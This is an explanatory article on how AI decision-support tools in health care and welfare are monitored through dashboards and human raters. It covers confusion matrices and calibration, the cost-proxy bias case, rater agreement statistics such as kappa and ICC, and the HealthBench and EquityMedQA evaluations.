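# Human evaluation and monitoring dashboards for AI decision support: how alignment and fairness are assessed

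## AI decision support and what it means to check it

AI decision support is software that advises a person who then makes the decision. The advice may be a number, a ranking or a written recommendation, and the person may be a doctor choosing a treatment, a caseworker ruling on a benefit claim, a recruiter or a judge. In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, on conditions explained in the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One condition, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and is not meant to rely primarily on it.

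The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical-records company Epic Systems, is a typical numerical risk score. It warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, because early treatment saves lives. The software recalculates a score between 0 and 100 for each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score crosses a threshold. Epic counted 731 US hospitals using version 2 in August 2025, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

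Suppose the doctor types the same patient's history into a language model and asks what to do. The model returns a page of prose with a likely diagnosis, two tests to order, and an antibiotic with a dose. No single recorded outcome can show whether the whole page is right. The diagnosis may be correct but the dose too high, or everything may be correct except that the page omits an allergy. The answer may also change if the doctor asks again. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that AI systems can behave differently under identical input conditions.

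A hospital can therefore check a risk score by calculation. It logs the score, waits for the outcome, compares the two and puts the result on a dashboard, a regularly updated display of metrics that usually has alarm thresholds. Written advice has to be read to be checked, so raters, people who did not handle the case, grade a sample of it against a rubric, a written set of criteria with a scale. In practice, each method can also be used on the other kind of output. Raters can judge whether a risk score's alerts made clinical sense, and a dashboard can count how often doctors accept a language model's draft.

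Published research on health care AI contains little of this checking. In *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026) reviewed 275 publications and found measures of workflow in 13 and explicit comparisons between patient groups in 20. They also found little attention to monitoring after deployment. The counts are rough because the reviewers relied largely on automatic rules to narrow more than 43,000 search results to those 275.

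### From input to corrective action

In autumn 2020, St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto introduced CHARTwatch on its general internal medicine ward. This early-warning system predicts whether a patient will die in hospital or need intensive care. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes the system in enough detail to follow a patient through it.

1. Input. Every hour a script pulls the patient's age, sex, laboratory results and vital signs from the hospital's databases. Some entries are nonsense (the training data included a body temperature of 6,932 °C), so the software trims extreme values. A dashboard can take its first measurements here, by counting missing or impossible values.
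2. Advice. The model sorts the patient into low, medium or high risk. "High risk" sends a page to the medical team's phone and the charge nurse's. Dashboard measurement: alerts per day, which averaged 2.6 for about 84 patients.
3. Human decision. A doctor decides what the alert means for this patient, and may depart from it (an override) or follow it too readily (automation bias). The hospital's protocol calls for vital signs every four hours after an alert. Dashboard measurement: the share of alerts after which staff did this, which rose from 65% in the first months to 74% in the winter of 2021–22.
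4. Outcome. The patient dies, moves to intensive care or recovers. This is the reference outcome, the recorded result against which the team judges the advice.
5. Log. The hospital's systems hold the score, the page and what followed.
6. Sample for raters. At this point clinicians who did not treat the patient would read a selection of charts and score the advice. The Toronto team relied mainly on routine data, which they admit lacks clinical context, and they name targeted chart review as one way to get it.
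7. Metric. A committee of doctors, nurses and a data scientist reviewed the dashboard measures, weekly at first and later monthly.
8. Alarm. Automatic emails went to the project team when a script failed. For accuracy, the committee had to notice a problem in the figures.
9. Corrective action. In March 2022, after staff complained that a few patients were setting off a great many alerts, the team silenced alerts after the fifth for any one patient.

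The team made another correction before any doctor saw an alert. They ran the model on live data for months without sending pages, and during that time the hospital changed its test for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. The new test reported values on a different scale, so the team rescaled them before feeding them to the model. Without that step, the model would have processed a routine laboratory result incorrectly for every patient who had one.

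*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the later steps of this chain as a general loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. In its radiology example, a radiologist who spots a false finding overrides it for that patient, a clinical safety officer watches dashboards for trends, and a clinical lead can suspend the tool for a whole class of scans. The radiologist and the clinical lead are overseers, with the duty and the power to reject advice or stop the system. A rater does not have this power, so a negative rating has no effect until an overseer acts on it.

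### Counting right and wrong advice

Most accuracy figures on a dashboard are calculated from a confusion matrix, a table with four cells. This invented example covers 1,000 patients, 100 of whom turn out to have the condition the tool looks for.

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| No alert | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

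The true positive rate, or sensitivity, is the share of patients with the condition who set off an alert, or 60 / 100 = 60%. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the condition who set off an alert, or 90 / 900 = 10%. (Medical papers often give specificity instead, which is 100% minus the false positive rate.) Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are for patients who have the condition, or 60 / 150 = 40%.

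Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. On a ward where only 20 patients in 1,000 have the condition, the same tool still catches 60% of them, which is 12, and still raises false alarms for 10% of the other 980, which is 98. Only 12 of its 110 alerts, or 11%, are right. The Toronto team chose their "high risk" threshold to reach a positive predictive value of 40%, because clinicians had said they would accept about two false alerts for each true one. In live use, on the same broad set of outcomes, the value was 27%.

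The table records only whether the tool raised an alert. Calibration concerns the risk score behind the alert. Among patients the tool assigns a 40% risk, about 40% should turn out to have the condition. Suppose the 150 patients with alerts had an average predicted risk of 60%. The tool would then have predicted 90 cases among them when 60 occurred, so it would be badly calibrated, yet every number in the table would stay the same. One can also compare calibration between groups. A tool has no calibration gap between groups A and B when people with the same score have the same average outcome in both groups, or E[Y | R, A] = E[Y | R, B], where Y is the outcome and R is the score.

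All these figures are estimates from a limited number of cases, and a confidence interval shows how far chance in the sample could have moved them. For a proportion p from n cases, the usual approximate 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The 60% true positive rate above comes from 100 patients, so its interval runs from about 50% to 70%. If only 20 of those patients belong to a minority group and the tool catches 12 of them, the estimate for that group is also 60%, but the interval runs from roughly 39% to 81%. The tool could therefore serve that group much worse than everyone else without the difference showing in the figures. The interval covers only sampling error, so if the reference outcome is the wrong one, more data will narrow the interval around the wrong quantity.

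### Error, misalignment and unfairness

Three kinds of fault in AI advice can occur independently and need different repairs. Random errors are misses or false alarms with no consistent direction. Misalignment is a systematic gap between the goal the advice serves and the purpose the organisation deployed it for. Unfairness means that errors or burdens fall more heavily on one group.

Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model makes many errors, but they come close to being random. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, at thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. It therefore missed the other 40%, and between 74% and 87% of the encounters it flagged involved no sepsis. When the team compared performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity, it varied with how common sepsis was in each group, and no group's results were notably better or worse than that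 pattern would predict. The errors were not entirely random, though, because the model separated patients with and without sepsis much better at some hospitals than at others. The group comparison also used an overall measure of how well the model ranked patients, which can hide differences in missed cases at the alert threshold.

Sepsis prediction models can be misaligned with clinicians' judgment even without any difference between patient groups. Many are trained on labels (the recorded answers in the training data) that mark the onset of sepsis by a research definition called Sepsis-3. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read accounts of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset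 (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8). A model that identified the Sepsis-3 onset exactly would therefore score perfectly against its label, but on average its alert would come seven hours after clinicians would have started treatment. This mismatch comes from the definition, which is the same for every patient. The survey measured clinicians' opinions on written cases, so it cannot show that patients would have done better with earlier treatment.

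The first version of the Epic model also failed to give hospitals what they wanted, a warning that doctors did not already have. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how often it ranked a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria. When the researchers excluded predictions made after clinicians had recognised the illness, the score fell to 0.47. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that she suspected some of the model's inputs reflected doctors' own suspicions. Version 2 does far better on this test. Wong and colleagues found scores of 0.80 to 0.90 against the first sign that clinicians had recognised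 sepsis.

The best-documented example of unfairness in a model whose target seems to match its job comes from British welfare. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to flag possibly fraudulent requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and a member of staff then decides. The department wants to find fraud, and the model learns from the outcomes of past requests, according to DWP's public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. But Computer Weekly reported in *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* that an internal analysis in February 2024 found statistically significant disparities in referrals and outcomes by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

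How much this matters is in dispute. In a later fairness assessment of DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department put the median extra delay at one day for flagged requests that staff later approved, though a median gives little information about the longest waits. The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into the nationality concerns and closed the matter in August 2026 with no further action, according to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). A disparity in referrals is not enough to determine whether a tool is unfair, because measures of fairness can conflict.

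### The algorithm that predicted cost

Many people learned to separate these faults from a case in which misalignment caused the unfairness. In the 2010s, US health systems used commercial algorithms to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of them at a large academic hospital, with records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the programme. For those above the 55th, a primary care doctor received the patient's details and considered whether to enrol them.

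The algorithm was meant to find patients with the greatest health needs, but it was trained to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year. Cost is a plausible proxy, or measurable substitute, for need because sicker people generally need and receive more care. But at the same level of illness, Black patients generated $1,801 less in cost per year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and time off work, and to worse relations between Black patients and the health system. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understated Black patients' needs. At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's risk score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, even though the algorithm did not use race as an input.

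A dashboard that tracked cost would have shown nothing wrong. Black and White patients with the same score had roughly the same later costs ($35,541 and $34,059 respectively in the top 5% of scores), so the tool was well calibrated for both groups on the outcome it predicted. The gap appeared only when the researchers replaced cost with direct measures of health, such as diagnoses, blood pressure and blood sugar. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

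Doctors in the loop did little to correct this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of the score would have given 18.3%, and by the researchers' test that difference could easily be due to chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%.

The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then rebuilt the model with the same kinds of data and the same training process, but changed the label from future cost to an index that combined cost with health. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

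## How human raters score AI advice, and how far they agree

Human raters can score the same advice differently if they tire, guess which answers came from a machine, or understand a criterion differently from their colleagues. Rating protocols are meant to prevent these errors.

### Drawing the sample

In a random sample, every piece of advice has the same chance of review, so the share of errors found estimates the share in daily use. Random sampling prevents reviewers from picking convenient or memorable cases, but it can miss rare harms. If one answer in 200 is dangerous, a random sample of 100 answers has only a 39% chance of containing at least one dangerous answer.

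Organisations can instead sample more heavily from cases where they expect problems, but then they have to correct for this before quoting an overall error rate. Suppose a hospital's system gave 10,000 pieces of advice last month, 1,000 of them about high-risk patients. Raters check 200 of the high-risk ones and find errors in 20%, then check 100 of the others and find errors in 4%. Pooling the two samples gives 44 errors in 300, or 15%. Weighting each group by its real share of the advice gives 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 4% = 5.6%.

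In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had five language models answer 26,598 questions from German medical flashcards, then chose a weighted sample of 3,800 questions for doctors to grade. For four fifths of the sample, no model had reproduced the reference answer word for word, and the team expected more mistakes there. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 59.2% of those questions correctly and 92.5% of the rest, so its overall score of 66% depends on the mix the team chose. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) notes that no method for deciding how many items need human review is widely used.

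### Hiding the source

Raters should not know which cases involved AI, because the label alone can change the score. In the experiments reported in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, members of the public rated medical advice 0.28 standard deviations less reliable when it was labelled as written by an AI instead of a human. Advice labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI, which is the normal case in decision support, did no better than advice labelled as written by an AI. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), an "expert" label raised the overall quality score of AI-written advice by 0.47 standard deviations compared with no label.

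Most teams remove names and logos so that raters can't tell which AI wrote an answer. *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support* renamed three chatbots System A, B and C. Raters can still learn that System B is usually good if the names stay fixed, so *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* reshuffled the codes for every question. Raters sometimes judge decisions made with and without AI, as a panel of doctors did for clinic visits in Kenya. The case notes then need to be cleared of anything that shows whether AI was used.

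Even with masking, raters may recognise a model by its wording or its tendency to make lists, as *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* notes. Of the 24 studies covered by the review *Assessing the information quality of AI-generated patient educational materials for diabetes*, six clearly reported full masking and 14 reported none.

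### Writing the rubric

Without a rubric, one rater may mark an answer down for an omission that another considers trivial. HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI published in 2025, provides a list of doctor-written criteria for each conversation. Each criterion is worth −10 to +10 points, and the score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available. Suppose a rubric gives +8 for asking about allergies before recommending an antibiotic, +5 for ordering a blood culture and −7 for an excessive dose. An answer that includes the allergy question and an excessive dose but no blood culture scores (8 − 7) / 13 ≈ 0.08.

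Clinicians disagree about what belongs in a rubric for scoring AI advice. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians wrote separate rubrics for the same cases, and the researchers used each rubric to rank the same 10 AI outputs. The median rank correlation between clinicians' rubrics (Kendall's tau) ranged from 0.38 to 0.57 across seven experiments. If there are no ties, two rubrics with correlations in that range agree on the order of 69% to 79% of pairs of outputs. So part of the disagreement about AI advice comes from the choice of criteria, before anyone rates the outputs.

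A rubric written for one country can also be wrong for another. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, changing emergency numbers, drug names and treatment guidelines. They then used a language model to grade the same answers against both the adapted criteria and a plain translation. On the modified criteria, 17.7% of verdicts changed, compared with 7.3% from regrading alone. The overall ranking of the chatbots barely changed, so the ranking alone would not have revealed the problem. Even a well-adapted rubric has no criterion for errors its writers did not foresee, so raters need somewhere to record them.

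### Choosing a scale

A yes/no scale is the easiest for raters to use and suits questions such as whether a dose is safe. Philipp and colleagues also let doctors abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge. The typical doctor abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Without that option, the doctors would have had to guess, and their guesses would have looked the same as informed ratings.

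Five-point scales can separate a slightly incomplete answer from a useless one, but some raters rarely leave the middle of the scale and others are generous throughout. Asking raters to compare answers avoids this problem, because a strict rater and a lenient one can produce the same ranking. Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, asked doctors which of the competing answers they preferred, with the sources hidden and the order random. In the hypospadias study, raters ranked all five chatbots. But a ranking sets no minimum standard, so the better of two dangerous answers still comes first. An organisation deciding whether to switch a tool on therefore needs raters to answer at least one question about whether each answer is safe in itself.

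### Training, double rating and disputes

Before scoring begins, raters practise on a few cases and compare results, so that they all use ratings such as "partly correct" in the same way. The two consultants in the laboratory medicine study piloted 10 cases together. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, two vascular surgeons went over borderline examples, such as answers with only a generic safety disclaimer or an incomplete list of warning signs.

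Too much training can make agreement misleading, because raters who have settled every doubtful point together will agree afterwards even if they settled it wrongly. In *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, five raters calibrated their reading of the rubric but were meant to keep their own judgment, and the team left the practice scores out of the results. The doctors in Philipp's study worked from written guidelines but never discussed cases, so their agreement is closer to what colleagues would show without practising together.

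Two people then score each case without seeing each other's marks. This catches mistakes and shows how much a score depends on who gave it. Hisada and colleagues also used reviewers who had not worked on the case before, because people who have edited a text tend to stay anchored to it.

Studies differ in how they resolve disagreements between two raters. In the laboratory study, raters discussed scores that differed by two or more points and any conflict over safety, and a third expert decided if they still disagreed. Discussion lets one rater point out a fact the other missed, but a confident rater can also persuade a colleague of a wrong answer. Philipp and colleagues avoided discussion and gave unresolved answers to a tenth doctor, whose vote settled 91.6% of them. That figure is less impressive than it sounds because, with two possible verdicts, a third vote always breaks a tie unless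 the third doctor abstains.

Majority voting can label an answer safe even when some raters have spotted a danger. In the lung cancer study, the majority of the five raters decided whether an answer counted as safe, so three raters who missed a danger would outvote two who spotted it. The hypospadias study used a lower threshold, treating two "severe" ratings among eight reviewers as strong agreement. The lower threshold makes more sense when the harm is rare and serious, because a false alarm only means reviewing the case again.

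Researchers should calculate agreement before raters resolve their disagreements, because afterwards all the ratings match. Doctors in Hisada's study agreed on 75.6% of their initial judgments of AI answers.

### Measuring agreement

Simple percentage agreement flatters raters when most cases are fine. Two raters who approve everything without reading it agree 100% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

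κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater gave verdicts at random but at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In both columns of this invented example, two raters agree on 90 of 100 cases.

| | Errors are rare | Errors are common |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag an error | 5 | 45 |
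| Only rater A flags it | 5 | 5 |
| Only rater B flags it | 5 | 5 |
| Neither flags it | 85 | 45 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

When each rater flags 10% of cases as errors, chance alone makes both flag 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and both pass 81% (0.9 × 0.9), for a total agreement of 82%. The raters agreed on 90%, which is 8 of the 18 points possible above chance (0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44). When each flags half the cases, chance agreement is 50%, so the same 90% is 40 of a possible 50 points (0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80). Both columns have ten disagreements, but these lower the score more when errors are rare because chance would produce only 18 disagreements, compared with 50 when errors are common.

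Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) reports that it tends to appear once one of two verdicts makes up more than 60% of cases, and recommends a coefficient called Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For the rare errors above, AC1 is 0.88, which is too generous, because when one rater flags an error, the other agrees only half the time. In the other column, the second rater agrees nine times in ten, yet AC1 is lower, at 0.80. An organisation looking for rare dangerous advice cares mostly about the flagged cases, and the low kappa correctly reflects the poor agreement on those. Publishing the four counts lets readers judge the agreement for themselves.

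The effect appears in Philipp's data. Pairs of doctors agreed on 89.1% of answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small model that was seldom right, with a kappa of 0.62. They agreed on only 82.9% of answers from the larger Gemma 3 27B, yet kappa was higher, at 0.66. A sample weighted towards errors will therefore often give a higher kappa than a random one, even when the same raters work equally well on both. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, advise against comparing kappa between studies except in broad terms.

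Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa, which handles exactly two raters, to larger panels by counting the pairs of raters who agree. If x of J raters choose a given category, x(x − 1) / (J(J − 1)) of the pairs agree on it, and summing over the categories gives the agreement for that case. When four of five raters call an answer safe, agreement is (4 × 3) / (5 × 4) = 0.6. The average over all cases is the observed agreement, Pₒ. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, calculate the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, by squaring each category's share of all ratings and adding the squares.

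Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement as α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It can be calculated when some ratings are missing, and it can count large disagreements as worse than small ones. Philipp and colleagues used it to measure how far doctors agreed on the difficulty of each question, weighting a disagreement between "easy" and "hard" four times as heavily as one between neighbouring grades. Alpha was only 0.21 for difficulty, compared with 0.60 for whether the answers were correct. Because the same doctors' ratings can be fairly reliable on one item of a form and nearly useless on another, each item needs its own coefficient.

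For numerical scores, the usual choice is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between cases:

ICC = V(cases) / (V(cases) + V(raters) + V(error))

This is the "absolute agreement" version. The "consistency" version leaves out V(raters), so a rater who always scores one point lower than a colleague does not lower it. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a gap between them shows that some raters are systematically harsher.

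| Statistic | Type of rating | Raters | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Categories (a weighted form suits ordered grades) | Two | Falls when one category is rare |
| Fleiss' kappa | Unordered categories | Same number for every case | Cannot handle missing ratings |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any | Two or more, gaps allowed | Mixes rater bias with random error |
| ICC | Scores | Two or more | Has several versions with different values |

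Published ICCs often describe the average of a panel's scores, which is more reliable than any one member's scores. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), averages over five experts had ICCs of 0.748 to 0.940. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k raters as kR / (1 + (k − 1)R), where R is the reliability of one rater. Solving for R gives a single-expert reliability of 0.37 to 0.76 in that study. A hospital that used the same rubric with only one rater per case would get reliability in this lower range.

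### What doctors disagreed about in HealthBench

An agreement coefficient measures how much raters disagree, but not why. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) looked for the cause in 60,896 yes/no judgments by 186 doctors on whether a chatbot response met a given criterion. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of the response-criterion pairs. Since they said yes 77% of the time, this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.36.

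The analysis attributed 2.4% of the variance in the labels to some doctors being stricter than others and 15.8% to some criteria being harder to meet. Neither factor explained the remaining 81.8%. Differences in strictness were thus a minor problem, and removing the votes of seven outlying doctors lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

Borgohain and Mariathas overstate the noise in the doctors' judgment by attributing the whole 81.8% to it. Their model has no term for the individual case, so that figure also includes differences between responses that the doctors agree on, such as one meeting a criterion and another failing it. With two yes/no graders, the variance within cases is half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. By this rough estimate, disagreement tied to the particular case still accounts for most of the variance, roughly 60 of the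 82 percentage points, and the other 20 or so are real differences between responses.

Hardly anything predicted which cases the doctors would disagree on. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed reliably, and a model trained on the full text of each case did no better than chance. The clearest predictor was the type of uncertainty, which another group of doctors had labeled for some of the questions. Graders disagreed on 13.2% of cases where the question raised no uncertainty and 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain. When information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, they disagreed on 28.0%, and the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high.

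Doctors may find it easy to agree that an answer should admit uncertainty, even when they would treat the patient differently. When information is missing, each grader has to imagine the rest of the case, and they may imagine different patients. The link between missing information and disagreement is an association, since nobody deleted facts from a complete question and had it graded again, and it explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Still, it suggests a simple precaution for decision support, which is giving raters the same record that the doctor and the software had instead of a summary.

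### Noise or information

The traditional view assumes that each case has one correct verdict and that each rating is an imperfect estimate of it, so averaging the ratings should bring the panel closer to the truth. Critics argue that some questions have more than one reasonable answer. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that majority labels discard real differences between people and train models to be overconfident about ambiguous cases. In evaluation, a majority label also makes an answer that two of five doctors endorsed look as wrong as one that none endorsed.

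Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide the variation in ratings into the difficulty of the item, the rater's lasting tendencies, momentary lapses, and real differences of interpretation. They found all four in a dataset of judgments about whether one sentence follows from another. In a hospital, these might be a blurred scan, a rater who has never worked in paediatrics, a rater at the end of a night shift, and two doctors who put different weights on a frail patient's comfort. They also propose a way to test whether ratings on a given task behave like noisy measurements of one correct answer or like several stable points of view.

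An organisation therefore has to settle the dispute item by item. A dose above the safe maximum is wrong however many raters approve it, so those who do should be corrected. When raters split over whether to continue aggressive treatment, the split may reflect values that patients hold too, and a single score would hide the disagreement. The most useful missing evidence is repeat grading, because if a rater reverses a verdict on the same case weeks later, the disagreement was at least partly noise. Nobody in the HealthBench data graded a case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who re-read slides with atypia, a borderline finding, agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

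### What more raters can and cannot fix

Averaging scores over more raters reduces random error, but each added rater helps less. *PainterBench* (2026), a test in which people score drawings for creativity, draws on earlier data in which a single rater's reliability was 0.39 and the average of eight raters reached 0.84. By the Spearman-Brown formula, three raters would give 0.66 and sixteen would give 0.91, so going from eight raters to sixteen would add only about 0.07.

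With a fixed budget, more raters per case means fewer cases, and recent studies reach different conclusions about the best balance. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), Pandita, Welty and colleagues conclude that the usual three to five raters are often too few. In their simulations with a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, some comparisons between two models worked best with 100 raters on 10 conversations. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), however, found that for ratings of emotion and dialogue, spreading the budget over more items worked better than concentrating it on fewer, at all 15 budget levels tested.

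The two results suit different purposes. Pandita's comparisons that favoured large panels used the whole spread of opinion on each item, while the forecasting study was designed to predict panel verdicts across as many items as possible. A hospital estimating an overall error rate should rate many cases, while one checking whether a type of advice divides its doctors needs many raters on a few cases. Philipp and colleagues combined the two approaches, assigning ten raters to each of 200 questions and two to each of the other 3,600.

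Pandita and colleagues also found that analysts overstate their certainty when they treat every rating as independent. If a lenient doctor scores 200 charts, for example, all 200 scores reflect the same person's leniency. In a dataset of online comments, the number of ratings needed to tell two models apart on accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500 once the analysis accounted for the same people having rated whole batches.

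In HealthBench, 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, so nearly every disagreement was a tie. More graders would show whether a disagreement came from a lone dissenter or an even split, but they would not add facts missing from the question or fix a badly written criterion.

A panel of raters cannot correct a mistake that most of its members share. If each rater independently judges a type of case correctly 80% of the time, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. If a common misconception lowers each rater's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time, which is worse than one rater alone. The remedy is to use a panel of different raters. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, two separate groups of doctors, one mostly junior and one mostly senior, graded the same 82,500 decisions. Comparing the groups can reveal verdicts that depend on who was asked.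 A conference abstract, *Pluralistic Human Evaluation as a Mission-Readiness Signal for Deployed AI*, argues that advice can get an acceptable average score even when one group of reviewers sees it fail badly. It gives no figure for how often that happens, but an organisation can check its own ratings by splitting them by group, provided that each group has enough raters for a meaningful comparison.

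## How raters look for bias in AI advice

Biased advice can look reasonable to the person reading it. A suggestion to start a patient on paracetamol may be sound, but it does not show whether the same model recommends morphine to patients of another race. Raters therefore need tasks that reveal these differences. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) at Google wrote rubrics for three such tasks in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*.

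### Three rating tasks

The simplest task is to judge one answer. The rater reads a question and the model's reply, then chooses between significant bias, minor bias and no bias. A rater who reports bias also marks which of six kinds it is:

- The answer is inaccurate for some groups, for instance by claiming that young people do not get joint disease.
- It leaves some groups out, as when advice on incontinence covers only women who have given birth.
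- It uses a stereotype.
- It describes a health gap between groups but omits causes outside people's control, such as poor access to diagnosis.
- It accepts a biased premise in the question.
- It could keep care, resources or information from some people.

Raters can also compare two answers to the same question and say which is more biased, or call it a tie. This suits an organisation choosing between two tools, though a tie can mean either that both answers are fair or that they are equally biased.

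To judge a counterfactual pair, the rater sees two questions that differ only in a person's identity or context, along with the answer to each. The rubric asks whether the ideal answers differ, how the actual answers differ, and whether the answers together show bias. A rater might score two invented pairs like this:

| | Broken thigh bone, severe pain | Three days of fever and chills |
|---|---|---|
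| What changes | The patient is White or Black | The patient lives in Oslo or rural Mozambique |
| The model's advice | Morphine for the White patient, paracetamol for the Black patient | Rest and fluids for both |
| Do the ideal answers differ? | No | Yes, the patient in Mozambique needs a malaria test |
| How do the actual answers differ? | Different content | Nearly identical |
| Do they show bias? | Yes, potential withholding of care | Yes, inaccurate for some people |

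In the fever pair, giving both patients the same advice puts the patient in Mozambique at risk, and different advice would have been medically justified. If the model had recommended a malaria test only for that patient, the rater should have reported no bias. A program that only counted differences between answers would miss the bias in the identical advice and wrongly report bias in the different advice.

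### What raters found with EquityMedQA

Pfohl's team also published EquityMedQA, seven datasets with 4,619 questions and question pairs, most of them written to provoke biased answers. The raters were 11 physicians, nine health equity experts (specialists in unfair health differences, from fields such as epidemiology and social work) and 262 members of the public, whom the paper calls consumers. They gave 17,099 ratings, mainly of answers from Med-PaLM 2, a Google medical language model.

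Equity experts reported bias in 12.6% of the answers to EquityMedQA questions, which are meant to provoke biased answers, and in 3.0% of the answers to common health searches. The higher figure therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a doctor would encounter bias in daily use.

All three groups rated answers to one mixed set of 140 ordinary and 100 adversarial questions.

| Raters | Ratings that reported bias | Answers a majority of the group called biased |
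|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 7.8% | 1.7% |
| Health equity experts | 22.0% | 8.0% |
| Consumers | 42.9% | 21.0% |

On the EquityMedQA questions, physicians reported bias about as often as equity experts (14.1% against 12.6%), so they were not simply more lenient. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that physicians may focus on biological explanations of illness while equity experts look for social ones. That could make the gap between the two groups depend on the questions, but the study did not test this.

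Consumers may notice things that experts miss, or they may report bias out of caution when they cannot judge the medical content. Consumers aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings, compared with 22% for those aged 65 or over. Black consumers reported it in 59% of their ratings and White consumers in 37%. After adjustment for age and gender, the odds of reporting bias were still about 1.8 times as high for Black consumers. Men and women did not differ reliably. An organisation that recruits whichever members of the public are easiest to reach could therefore get a very different rate of reported bias for the same tool.

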